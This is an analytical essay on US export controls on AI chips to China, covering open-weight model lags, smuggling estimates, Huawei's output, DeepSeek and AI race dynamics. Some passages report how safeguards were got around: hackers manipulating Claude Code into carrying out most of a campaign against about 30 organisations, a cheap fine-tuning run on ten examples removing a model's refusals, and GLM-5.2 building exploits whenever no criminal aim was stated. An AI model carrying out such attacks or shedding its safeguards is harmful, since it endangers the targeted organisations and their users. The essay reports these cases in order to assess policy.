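Open-weight models spare a misuser from having to train his own model, and many of the best are Chinese. Several groups have estimated how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's service. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* in July 2026. The same month, its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), released its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, on a model from the Beijing company Z.ai. The latest figure comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page of findings.

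| Source | Date of estimate | Ability tested | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier on 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program. AISI also built simulated company networks for the models to break into. One has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far on this network as a closed model almost seven months older. The networks had no human defenders, so success there does not prove that a model could break into a well-guarded company.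 AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap had narrowed by the summer of 2026.

These lags are much shorter than the delays in the formula's table, but they do not measure the effect of the controls. Open-weight developers might lag for lack of money or talent even if they could buy any chip, and American companies publish open-weight models too, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 and Google's Gemma 4 in April 2026. The lags do show how long the world has between the first appearance of a capability and its appearance in a model that nobody can recall.

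The best argument that chip controls hinder terrorists is that they delay the release of models terrorists could download. If a shortage of chips delays Z.ai by six months, everyone waiting to download its model is delayed too. But the controls help only until the release, because a terrorist who can download the model needs nothing that BIS regulates at the training stage.

Safeguards inside the model offer little protection. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests in CAISI's tests, but it never refused to build working exploits when the request stated no criminal purpose. Anyone who has the parameters can also train the refusals away. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which training on ten examples, costing less than 20 cents, broke a model's safeguards. The researchers did this through OpenAI's paid service, so closed models are also vulnerable if the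 developer lets customers retrain them, although OpenAI can close a customer's account.

Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, opposes restrictions that come without alternatives. He argues that people who lose access to monitored services will move to smuggled chips, offshore providers and models on their own machines, where nobody can see what they do. The smuggling cases he cites show that some buyers evade controls, but not that this increases misuse overall. His argument is stronger for ordinary users, who would otherwise stay on a monitored service, than for terrorists, who already have reason to hide.

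Open-weight models also help defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions. A critic quoted in the same article replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital can't. A few months' warning helps only those who can act in that time. Some fixes also help attackers, because browser makers often publish a repair in their source code before users receive the update. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn such repairs for Firefox into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

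### Using, stealing and copying American models

Attackers can also use the best American models directly. In November 2025 Anthropic reported catching hackers doing this two months earlier, a case Chhabra also described to the Senate. The company had high confidence that the hackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group. They manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into attacking about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, manufacturers and government agencies. Claude did roughly 80 to 90% of the tactical work, including finding flaws, exploiting them and cataloguing stolen passwords, and people stepped in only for the main decisions. At its busiest it made thousands of requests, often several per second.

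These figures come from Anthropic, which had an interest in portraying its model as powerful and China as a threat. Even so, the case is a problem for the argument that withholding chips limits misuse. China is the main target of the controls, yet a group working for its government did not need to obtain any restricted chips for this attack, because Claude ran on Anthropic's computing power. Anthropic did not offer Claude in China, but a ban in the terms of service does little to stop hackers who lie about their location.

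Chhabra treated the campaign as a sign of what China could do if it matched American AI. That is a reasonable worry, but monitoring is what worked here. Anthropic could see the activity and cut it off because the model ran on its own service. If the hackers had run an equally capable open-weight model on their own machines, Anthropic could not have seen what they were doing. Chhabra also asked Congress to consider denying Chinese-headquartered companies access to leading American models, which fits this case better than a chip ban.

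Stealing a trained model is another way around the controls. The parameters of a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train fit on a few hard drives, and a thief who copies them doesn't need the chips used to train it. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends security strong enough to stop terrorists and disloyal employees, but not a superpower. It argues that stopping China's intelligence services could take years and would mean removing the Chinese nationals who make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies. It also argues that releasing a model publicly could be far worse than theft by a rival state, because the model would also reach terrorists, who are much more likely than states to make bioweapons. In January 2025, the US government tried to control exports of the parameters themselves through the short-lived AI diffusion rule.

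A developer can copy a strong model without breaking in by using distillation, which means sending the model a large number of questions and training its own model on the answers. The developer still needs chips, but fewer, because the stronger model has already done much of the compute-intensive learning. Chhabra told the Senate that Chinese laboratories use distillation to make up for their shortage of compute, but he did not estimate how much it helps. If it helps a lot, improvements in American models that the public can use also improve Chinese ones, and a larger American lead in chips will not produce an equally large lead in capability.

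### Running a model takes chips too

Supporters have a good reply to much of this, which is that a downloaded, stolen or copied model still needs chips to run. Amodei wanted the government to ban even the H20, which is better suited to running models than to training them. CAISI used H200s and newer Nvidia chips to run GLM-5.2 for its tests, so the strongest open-weight models still need data-centre hardware to run at full quality and reasonable speed.

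Withholding chips could limit a state's misuse of AI even if the state had a perfect copy of the best American model. Armies and police forces that rely on AI have to run models constantly and on a huge scale, as would a government that wanted millions of AI systems doing research at once. A country with a tenth of the chips could run only about a tenth as many copies of the model at the same speed.

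A small group needs little money for the computing power to misuse a model. AISI estimated that one long attempt on its simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the weaker DeepSeek V4-Pro. A gang could make a thousand attempts with GLM-5.2 for $46,000, and it could rent the chips instead of owning them. It could also wait for smaller models to improve. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of the best models within a year. Someone who wants help with a pathogen may need only a few long conversations, which a gaming computer could handle.

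## What the controls did to China's computing power

The case for withholding chips from China depends on whether the controls have left it with fewer than it would otherwise have had. Analysts can make only rough estimates of how much computing power China has and how far its best models trail American ones, and they cannot observe what it would have had without the controls.

### China's share of the world's AI chips

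Most public estimates come from Epoch AI, which converts every chip into H100-equivalents. According to its *AI Chip Owners*, Epoch divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 does about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Like TPP, this measure ignores memory. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also uses it, but warns that peak speed alone doesn't fully capture computing power.

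Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, while Google alone owned about 25%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Epoch based these figures on chipmakers' revenue, company disclosures and analysts' estimates, and left out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. A newer estimate, summarised in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, uses customs records to work out where chips went rather than who owns them. By that estimate, 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including the chips China makes itself.

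Estimates of China's share also depend on the unit. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* takes the share from Epoch's ownership data but measures it in gigawatts, and gets about 11%. Measuring by power draw makes a country with less efficient chips look stronger. Any of these figures could also be too low. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat data on Chinese computing power as a lower bound, because the data cover only verified systems and China discloses little.

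Epoch found that the share owned by Chinese companies had fallen over time. Supporters of the controls would hope to see this decline, but American companies have also spent far more. According to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026), private AI investment was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. These figures leave out Chinese state money, and some Chinese companies might have spent more if they could have bought the chips they wanted. Still, the controls don't explain the whole gap. A country's computing power can also grow while its share falls. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the world's AI computing power has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, so a country whose share halved in a year would still have 65% more than before.

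Prices are a more direct sign that the controls hurt. Chinese buyers spent almost $18 billion on H20s before the ban of April 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), and got about 220,000 H100-equivalents, at roughly $82,000 each. Epoch's list of smuggling cases values H100s at about $25,000 each before the smuggler's mark-up. Buyers of H20s therefore paid more than three times as much for raw computation, though the chip's good memory was also worth something to them.

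### Chips that got through anyway

At those prices smuggling made sense. Even at double the manufacturer's price, a banned H100 gave more computation per dollar than a legal H20.

Grunewald and Fist (2025) produced the best-known estimate of chip smuggling in 2024 in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). They multiplied the number of black-market sellers by the number of chips each might sell in a year, anywhere from about 200 to 12,000. Two later estimates run to the end of 2025.

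| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The three estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. Zakaria started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch borrowed part of the CNAS method.

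Epoch also made a second estimate by adding up the chips that prosecutors and journalists had described as diverted or missing, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusting for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The adjustment for undetected smuggling matters more, because 100,000 detected chips imply 125,000 in all if investigators catch 80% of smuggling, but a million if they catch 10%. Epoch allowed for this whole range and took 25% as its middle value, based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, though nobody has measured the detection rate for chips.

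In a separate check of trade records, Epoch AI found in September 2026 that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Mismatches in trade statistics can have innocent causes, but this one is large and is on a route investigators already suspected.

In the biggest prosecution, the US Justice Department indicted several employees of the American server maker Supermicro, accusing them of selling $2.5 billion of servers with Nvidia chips to a front company that sent them on to China. The indictment explicitly traces $510 million worth to China, all in April and May 2025, though Epoch AI reads other passages as implying that at least half of the chips arrived. In a much smaller case against Hao Global, a plea deal indicates that 1,776 H100s reached China. Singapore arrested three people suspected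 of diverting servers worth $390 million, according to Quartz.

Another large case has not led to a conviction. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 or so may not have gone to China. Supermicro and Megaspeed together account for nearly 90% of the computing power in Epoch's list of diversion cases, so the total could fall considerably if either allegation proved false.

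Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has maintained that there is "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", arguing that the servers weigh nearly two tons and are easy to track. Quartz reported that Kessler, the head of BIS, contradicted him. The Hao Global plea makes Huang's position hard to defend.

Epoch's figures imply that China had obtained about 1.2 million H100-equivalents legally or from its own factories by the end of 2025. Adding the central estimate for smuggled chips raises that to nearly 1.9 million, or between 8 and 9% of the world total. Smuggling on this scale badly weakens the controls, but they still have some effect.

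### What Huawei can make

Huawei's Ascend processors are the main alternative to Nvidia's chips in China. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia will sell 5.9 million chips. The gap in computing power is wider because Nvidia's chips are much faster. Huawei's chips would provide the equivalent of 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. Even the estimate most favourable to Huawei in Epoch's range is only 6%.

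Epoch AI blames memory for most of the shortfall in 2026. The table gives its estimate of where Huawei gets the memory for each kind of chip.

| Ascend chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower Chinese memory, not HBM | 750,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled Samsung HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Two-thirds of the Ascends that use HBM therefore depend on foreign stacks. Huawei stockpiled these before the HBM controls of December 2024, and Epoch expects the supply to run out this year. Huawei also stockpiled processors, and a teardown of the 910C found processor dies from TSMC in Taiwan. IFP's *The H20 Problem* reports that TSMC helped produce over three million advanced dies for Chinese companies, sometimes in violation of US rules. Some of China's apparent self-sufficiency in 2025 thus came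 from foreign production.

Fabrication is the other bottleneck. Huawei now relies on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, which cannot buy extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

An immature process also leaves more defects, and one in the wrong place can ruin a die. If defects fall at random, the share of good dies is roughly e^(−DA), where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the die's area in square centimetres. With one defect for every five square centimetres, 26% of 665-square-millimetre dies would work, compared with 45% of 400-square-millimetre dies. Those are about the sizes of the dies in the 910C and the 950, respectively, and Epoch thinks Huawei shrank them for this reason. The smaller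 dies each have less processing power. The 950DT does about half as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

Huawei can partly compensate by linking more chips. Its CloudMatrix system connects 384 Ascend chips, compared with 72 processors in Nvidia's equivalent, but this uses up chips that are already scarce.

Chinese HBM production is growing quickly, and Epoch expects Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. But over the same period, the computing power Nvidia gets from each gigabyte should rise from nearly three times Huawei's to nine times. Multiplying 11 by 9 gives a gap of about 100-fold, so Epoch thinks Huawei's output could be only about 1% of Nvidia's in 2028 if Huawei had no foreign memory.

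Supporters of the controls sometimes claim a larger gap than these estimates support. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, claims that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output. On Epoch's estimates, a 26-fold increase would match everything Nvidia sells in 2026.

Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia had the computing power of about 81,000 H100 chips in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), which relied on satellite images and company disclosures. That is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

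### How far behind the best Chinese models are

The gap between American and Chinese models is much smaller than the gap between the two countries' chip stocks. On Epoch AI's index of general ability, Chinese models trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, and the gap stayed between four and 14 months.

In the spring of 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro and found it about eight months behind American models (CAISI 2026). DeepSeek's own results had put V4 level with American models only two months older. On published science questions, V4 scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. CAISI also used private problems that DeepSeek could not have prepared for. On those that involved rewriting programs in another language, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Like BIS, CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so it isn't a disinterested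 judge, but it had committed to these tests before it saw the results.

The lag seemed to shrink in July 2026, when the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding, such as designing web pages, on Arena, a site that ranks models. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up, and the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the remaining gap at a couple of weeks. But The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* described a large deficit in turning software flaws into working attacks. That finding is uncertain because CAISI based K3's cyber score on a single test with 41 tasks.

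Part of the disagreement over how far Chinese models lag behind American ones is about how to measure the lag. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that new models come out months apart and rarely score the same. An analyst can compare a Chinese model with the American model that scores just above it, which understates the lag, or with the one just below, which overstates it. Fitting a curve to each country's models avoids this problem, but then one exceptional release has little effect on the estimate.

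### DeepSeek, claimed by both sides

DeepSeek trained V3, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million chip-hours, which comes to $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour, and V3 became known as the "$6 million" model.

The reported hours are believable, because Epoch AI's estimate that V3 took 3.4 × 10^24 operations implies that each chip worked at about a third of its theoretical 16-bit speed. But DeepSeek said the cost covered only the final training run, not earlier research and failed experiments. DeepSeek also calculated the cost as if it had rented the chips, though it reportedly had about $1 billion worth of Hopper chips. It later said that training R1 from V3 cost about $294,000 on 512 H800s, which doesn't include the cost of training V3.

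Critics took V3 and R1 as proof that the controls had failed or even backfired. John Villasenor, writing for the Brookings Institution in January 2025, argued that the controls had pushed Chinese engineers to get more out of limited hardware. DeepSeek's account of V3 provides direct evidence of this. Its engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800 to move data between chips, and limited how many servers each piece of text had to visit. They did this partly to work around the H800's slower links, which were a result of American policy. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) makes the same argument more broadly, crediting better memory management and synthetic data, but concedes that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power.

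DeepSeek's other main savings would have been worthwhile even without the export controls. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each fragment of text, and American developers, who faced no chip ban, had used similar designs.

Supporters of the controls quoted DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who had said that money was never the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, another CNAS report, cites his remark to argue that computing power still matters. Egan adds that R1 came a little more than four months after OpenAI's comparable o1, and that reproducing a known advance is cheaper than making it first. Many people also believe that DeepSeek learned from o1's answers.

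Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND argued that critics had judged the controls too early, because DeepSeek had trained on chips it could buy legally and data centres keep their chips for years. In his view, the shortage would show only when developers needed far more chips for newer models or had to serve many more users.

These readings are compatible for January 2025 but lead to different expectations afterwards. If the effect was only delayed, the gap between models should have grown, as Egan also expected. The gap in chips did grow, but eighteen months after R1 the gap in general ability had not clearly grown, and K3 had made it look smaller. This is evidence against the delayed-effect reading, but it isn't decisive, because smugglers were by then bringing in Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips and Chinese developers may have copied from American models.

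V4 does little to settle the matter. CAISI tested it on Nvidia H200s and B200s in the cloud, but its report does not identify the chips DeepSeek used. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips have begun to run popular models and power some training. The delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese processors. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines that claim alongside a leaked transcript in which Liang discusses Huawei's systems. A leak and a company's unconfirmed claim are weak evidence, but a confirmed run of that size would show that the chip ban no longer prevents large-scale training.

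### Did the controls speed up China's own chip industry?

China was trying to make its own chips long before October 2022. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, and Huawei launched its first Ascend chips in 2018 and 2019. In July 2022 the analysis firm TechInsights reported that SMIC was already making chips with a 7-nanometre process. So neither the Ascend nor SMIC's move to 7 nanometres could have been a response to the October rule.

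They could still be responses to earlier American pressure. The United States had put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, and Egan dates controls on chipmaking equipment for China to the same year. Anyone who treats 2022 as the start will mistake some reactions to American policy for an independent Chinese plan.

It is hard to tell how much of the investment fund's growth was planned and how much was a reaction to the controls. The fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024, close to $100 billion in total. Raising money every five years suggests a plan. The jump in 2024 looks more like a reaction, but the AI boom had also made chips more valuable by then.

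Huawei's sales are better evidence that the controls boosted Chinese chipmaking. By early 2026 Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of new AI computing power in China, which Epoch AI attributes to the pause in H20 exports. But removing imports raises the domestic share of the market even when domestic factories make nothing extra, so the controls boosted chipmaking only if Huawei and SMIC produce more than they otherwise would have.

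The controls have opposing effects on Huawei. The chip ban gives it customers who would rather have bought elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips when they can get them, because the software for Chinese chips is full of bugs and poorly documented. But the equipment and memory controls stop Huawei from meeting the demand. The chip ban may have made China more determined to make chips, while the equipment and memory controls may have reduced the number it could make.

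Researchers could get better evidence by comparing SMIC's expansion plans from before October 2022 with what it then built. They could also compare investment in chips covered by the controls with investment in older chips that aren't. If both rose equally, the controls probably weren't the cause. Another test is whether Chinese companies cancel Ascend orders when Nvidia's chips become available again, but Beijing's own limits on H200 imports make that test unreliable. For now, there is good evidence that the controls moved Chinese customers towards Huawei, but only weak evidence that they brought forward the date of Chinese self-sufficiency.

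### What American chip companies lost

The companies warned that losing Chinese sales would leave them less money for research. Matteo Crosignani and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York studied American suppliers whose Chinese customers came under export controls. They found that the suppliers lost $130 billion in stock market value and their profitability, employment and bank borrowing fell. The suppliers did not replace the lost customers with new ones at home or in friendly countries. The study covers export controls in general, so it does not isolate the effect of the AI chip rules.

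The predicted cut in research did not happen at Nvidia, the company with the most to lose. Its annual research spending rose from about $7.3 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2023 to $12.9 billion two years later, though it might have spent even more with Chinese sales. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports that Nvidia sold no H20s in China in the quarter that ended in July 2025, and that its H20 sales fell by $4 billion from the quarter before. Its revenue from data-centre processors and related equipment was still $33.8 billion that quarter, 50% more than a year earlier. A toolmaker that did not benefit from the AI boom had less growth elsewhere to make up for lost Chinese sales.

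### How much delay this adds up to

The customs-based shares imply that the United States has about seven times China's AI computing power. The earlier formula with g = 4 gives a delay of about 17 months for a sevenfold shortage. Epoch and CAISI measured gaps closer to seven or eight months. National totals are a crude guide because no developer has its country's whole stock, and copying shortens the delay.

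The measured lag could be larger or smaller than the delay the controls caused. Chinese developers have much less money and might have trailed by several months anyway, in which case the controls explain only part of the lag. If they would have pulled ahead with unrestricted access to chips, the controls delayed them by more than the measured lag. The index averages begin in 2023, after the first rule, so they can't be compared with an earlier trend. A delay of some months fits the evidence best, and there is little evidence for claims of several years.

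The figures are even less useful for judging whether the controls prevented misuse. They do not count cyberattacks or weapons projects that failed for lack of chips, and no public estimate of China's computing power separates the army's share from the rest. A national shortage might not affect the army if the government gives it priority. One per cent of China's estimated stock at the end of 2025 would be about 19,000 H100-equivalents, or nine times the size of the cluster that trained V3.

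## How the controls could speed up a race, and the case that they slow it

Even if the controls have delayed Chinese developers by only a few months, that could change how carefully both sides work. Critics expect the side that falls behind to hurry, and they expect both sides to cite the race as a reason to avoid safety rules. Supporters expect the leader to have time for safety work that it would otherwise skip.

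Most scholars who write about this study a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that at least matches the most capable humans at every kind of mental work, or to superintelligence, which would far surpass them. They write less about chips. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, describe a racing country as one whose priorities are to avoid slowing its own developers and to slow its competitors. A chip ban fits the second priority, but a government that bans chip sales can still impose strict safety rules at home. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, likewise distinguish racing to superintelligence from seeking a general technological lead over China, which was the main American aim when they wrote.

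### Denial as a sign of hostility

Chinese leaders may take a chip ban as proof that the United States wants to hold their country back, whatever reasons it gives. The legal scholars Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025) call the October 2022 rule an "economic bomb" and write that American officials meant to cut off chips used in China's broader economy as well as its military and surveillance. Paul Triolo, in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, argues that American worries about the misuse of AI turned into worries about China. In his account, slowing China became the defensive half of a policy that also aimed to help American companies reach AGI. A Chinese official who sees the controls that way has little reason to think that being careful with AI would restore access to the chips.

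How much the signal matters depends on the game the two countries are playing. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so signals change nothing. Katzke and Futerman think a race to superintelligence is instead a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to hold back as long as the other does. In their example, each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. A country that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back scores 10p on average and racing scores 2p + (1 − p), so holding back is better whenever p is above one in nine, or about 11%. The numbers are only illustrative, but with payoffs like these a hostile signal could do harm. If a chip ban convinced Beijing that Washington was almost certainly racing, Beijing would race too.

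Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with a prisoner's dilemma. They lower the payoff for both countries racing, because that would be so dangerous, and for racing alone, because the winner might not be able to dominate anyone. Each country then gets 3 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But with these payoffs, racing is never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races, so any doubt about the rival still favours racing. They warn against relying on the exact numbers, but this result depends only on how the payoffs are ordered. Their case therefore depends on their other claims, that restraint makes the rival less likely to race and that agreements or deterrence can change the payoffs.

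*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to examine whether self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

Whether China is racing at all is disputed. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, concluded in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the story of China rushing to build superintelligence was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote him and agree that China was not obviously talking or behaving, at least in public, as if it wanted to reach superintelligence first. They fear that China might start racing if it came to believe the American story.

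This finding is also a problem for critics of the controls. Ó hÉigeartaigh released his paper more than two and a half years after the chip ban began, so if China still wasn't racing to superintelligence, the ban hadn't provoked it into doing so. Critics can reply that the reaction may come later, once Chinese leaders take superintelligence seriously, and nobody can rule that out. But so far the evidence for such a reaction consists mostly of models and official protests.

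### More spending in China, fewer rules at home

The controls may also lead China to spend more on its own chip industry. Phenomenal World (2025) judged the Biden-era restrictions at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. The controls did move Chinese customers towards Huawei, but the evidence that they brought Chinese self-sufficiency closer is weak. Even if they did, money for chip factories speeds up Chinese AI only once the factories produce chips, and until then Chinese developers can't spend that money on training models. More spending doesn't by itself make anyone less careful, and it adds to a race mainly by shrinking the American lead later.

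There is better evidence that people use the rivalry as an argument against regulation. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Its backers said the country needed the ban to avoid losing the AI race to China, but Congress never enacted it. OpenAI warned the government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". In August 2026 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, stressed "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", combining the two priorities that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe. Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, sees the same competitive logic limiting regulation in China.

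This argument predates the controls. According to the AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0*, industry has used talk of a US–China arms race against regulation since the mid-2010s, years before the first chip rule. The controls may have made the argument more persuasive, because a government that bans chip sales on security grounds has accepted that AI is a security contest. They could also weaken it, because a company will find it harder to claim that a safety test would let China win if everyone knows that China is short of chips.

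Abiri also questions whether a lead is worth giving up safety rules for. He reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. If a lead can shrink that quickly, a country that drops its safety rules to gain a few months may soon have neither the lead nor the rules. This argument also counts against relying on chip controls for a lasting lead. Chatham House compares chip controls with controls on spyware, a market that brokers and resellers reportedly helped to grow despite regional export controls and trade bans.

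### Taiwan

The most dangerous outcome this argument raises is a war over Taiwan, where TSMC makes Nvidia's leading chips. As long as Chinese companies can buy those chips, a war that wrecked the factories would hurt both China and the United States. The controls reduce what China would lose, while American companies depend on the factories as much as ever. This weakens one of China's reasons for avoiding a war, and that reason would weaken further if Chinese companies learned to make good chips themselves.

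Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. Katzke and Futerman describe a more direct route to war. If Chinese leaders thought an American superintelligence would give Washington a decisive military advantage, such as the ability to disable China's nuclear weapons, they might attack the project before it was finished. The targets could include data centres and chip factories, and the factories that matter most to American developers are in Taiwan. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about advanced AI in which the states that fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

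Rendall and colleagues give several good reasons to doubt that this would happen. Political leaders are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see it. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either starting a war over an activity that looks harmless. China's claim to Taiwan is also much older than the AI industry, and chips would be only one of many losses from an invasion. China also still depends partly on TSMC, which makes the Nvidia chips that China buys or smuggles. The controls probably do increase the risk, but nobody has shown that they increase it by much. The argument gives some support to selling China a limited number of chips, since that would preserve its stake in TSMC's factories.

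### Why a ban might slow a race

Supporters reply that a rival without chips cannot race, and that a country with no close rival has less reason to rush. An example from Katzke and Futerman shows how this could work, although they use it to explain why states race. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if they build one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if they don't. If they think the two outcomes are equally bad, they will build it. But if a shortage of chips cut the chance of China building one to 5%, they would do better to wait.

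A chip ban doesn't necessarily slow AI development as a whole. Advanced chips are scarce, so American buyers can usually take those that can't be sold to China. The January 2026 policy on H200 sales reflected this assumption by requiring exporters to certify that they would not delay American orders. Withholding chips may therefore slow Chinese developers and speed up American ones. That would widen the American lead without giving the world more time before dangerous systems appear.

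How the leader uses its lead is therefore crucial. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in June 2024 that a healthy lead would let the United States give up part of it to do extra work on preventing misalignment while AI was rapidly improving itself. Washington could then, he argued, use its position of strength to set up an international safety regime.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing, but they explain well why time would help. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next replaces it. Many safety methods also assume that someone can stop, since a test that finds a dangerous capability is of little use to a developer who will release the model anyway. They concede that slowing down has a drawback, because researchers may need powerful systems to learn how to align them, and may need AI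 to help with the research. But they think laws, treaties and institutions can't speed up in the same way.

Not all supporters of the controls want the United States to use its lead to slow down. At a Johns Hopkins debate that IT Brief New Zealand covered, Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund and the former congressman Will Hurd argued that chip controls could give the United States a real advantage, which is a reason to want the lead whether or not the country then slows down. Gorman quoted DeepSeek's founder saying that Chinese developers have to use twice the power for the same results.

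Katzke and Futerman doubt that a lead could be both safe and useful. If China can steal American models, the lead will not last. If it can't, and it sees itself losing, it may attack. It would have less reason to attack if it thought it could still win, but then the race would be close and the leader would have no time to spare for safety. This argument is strongest for a lead that promises military domination. A lead of a few months in chatbots and coding tools promises far less, and China has not attacked any data centres over it.

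### Two teams and a choice of safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), written nine years before the first chip rule, presents a simple model of a race to build the first powerful AI. The model can be used to weigh the effect of a larger lead against the effect of greater hostility between teams. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works as intended with probability s, using the winning team's level of safety. Otherwise there is a disaster, and every team gets a payoff of 0.

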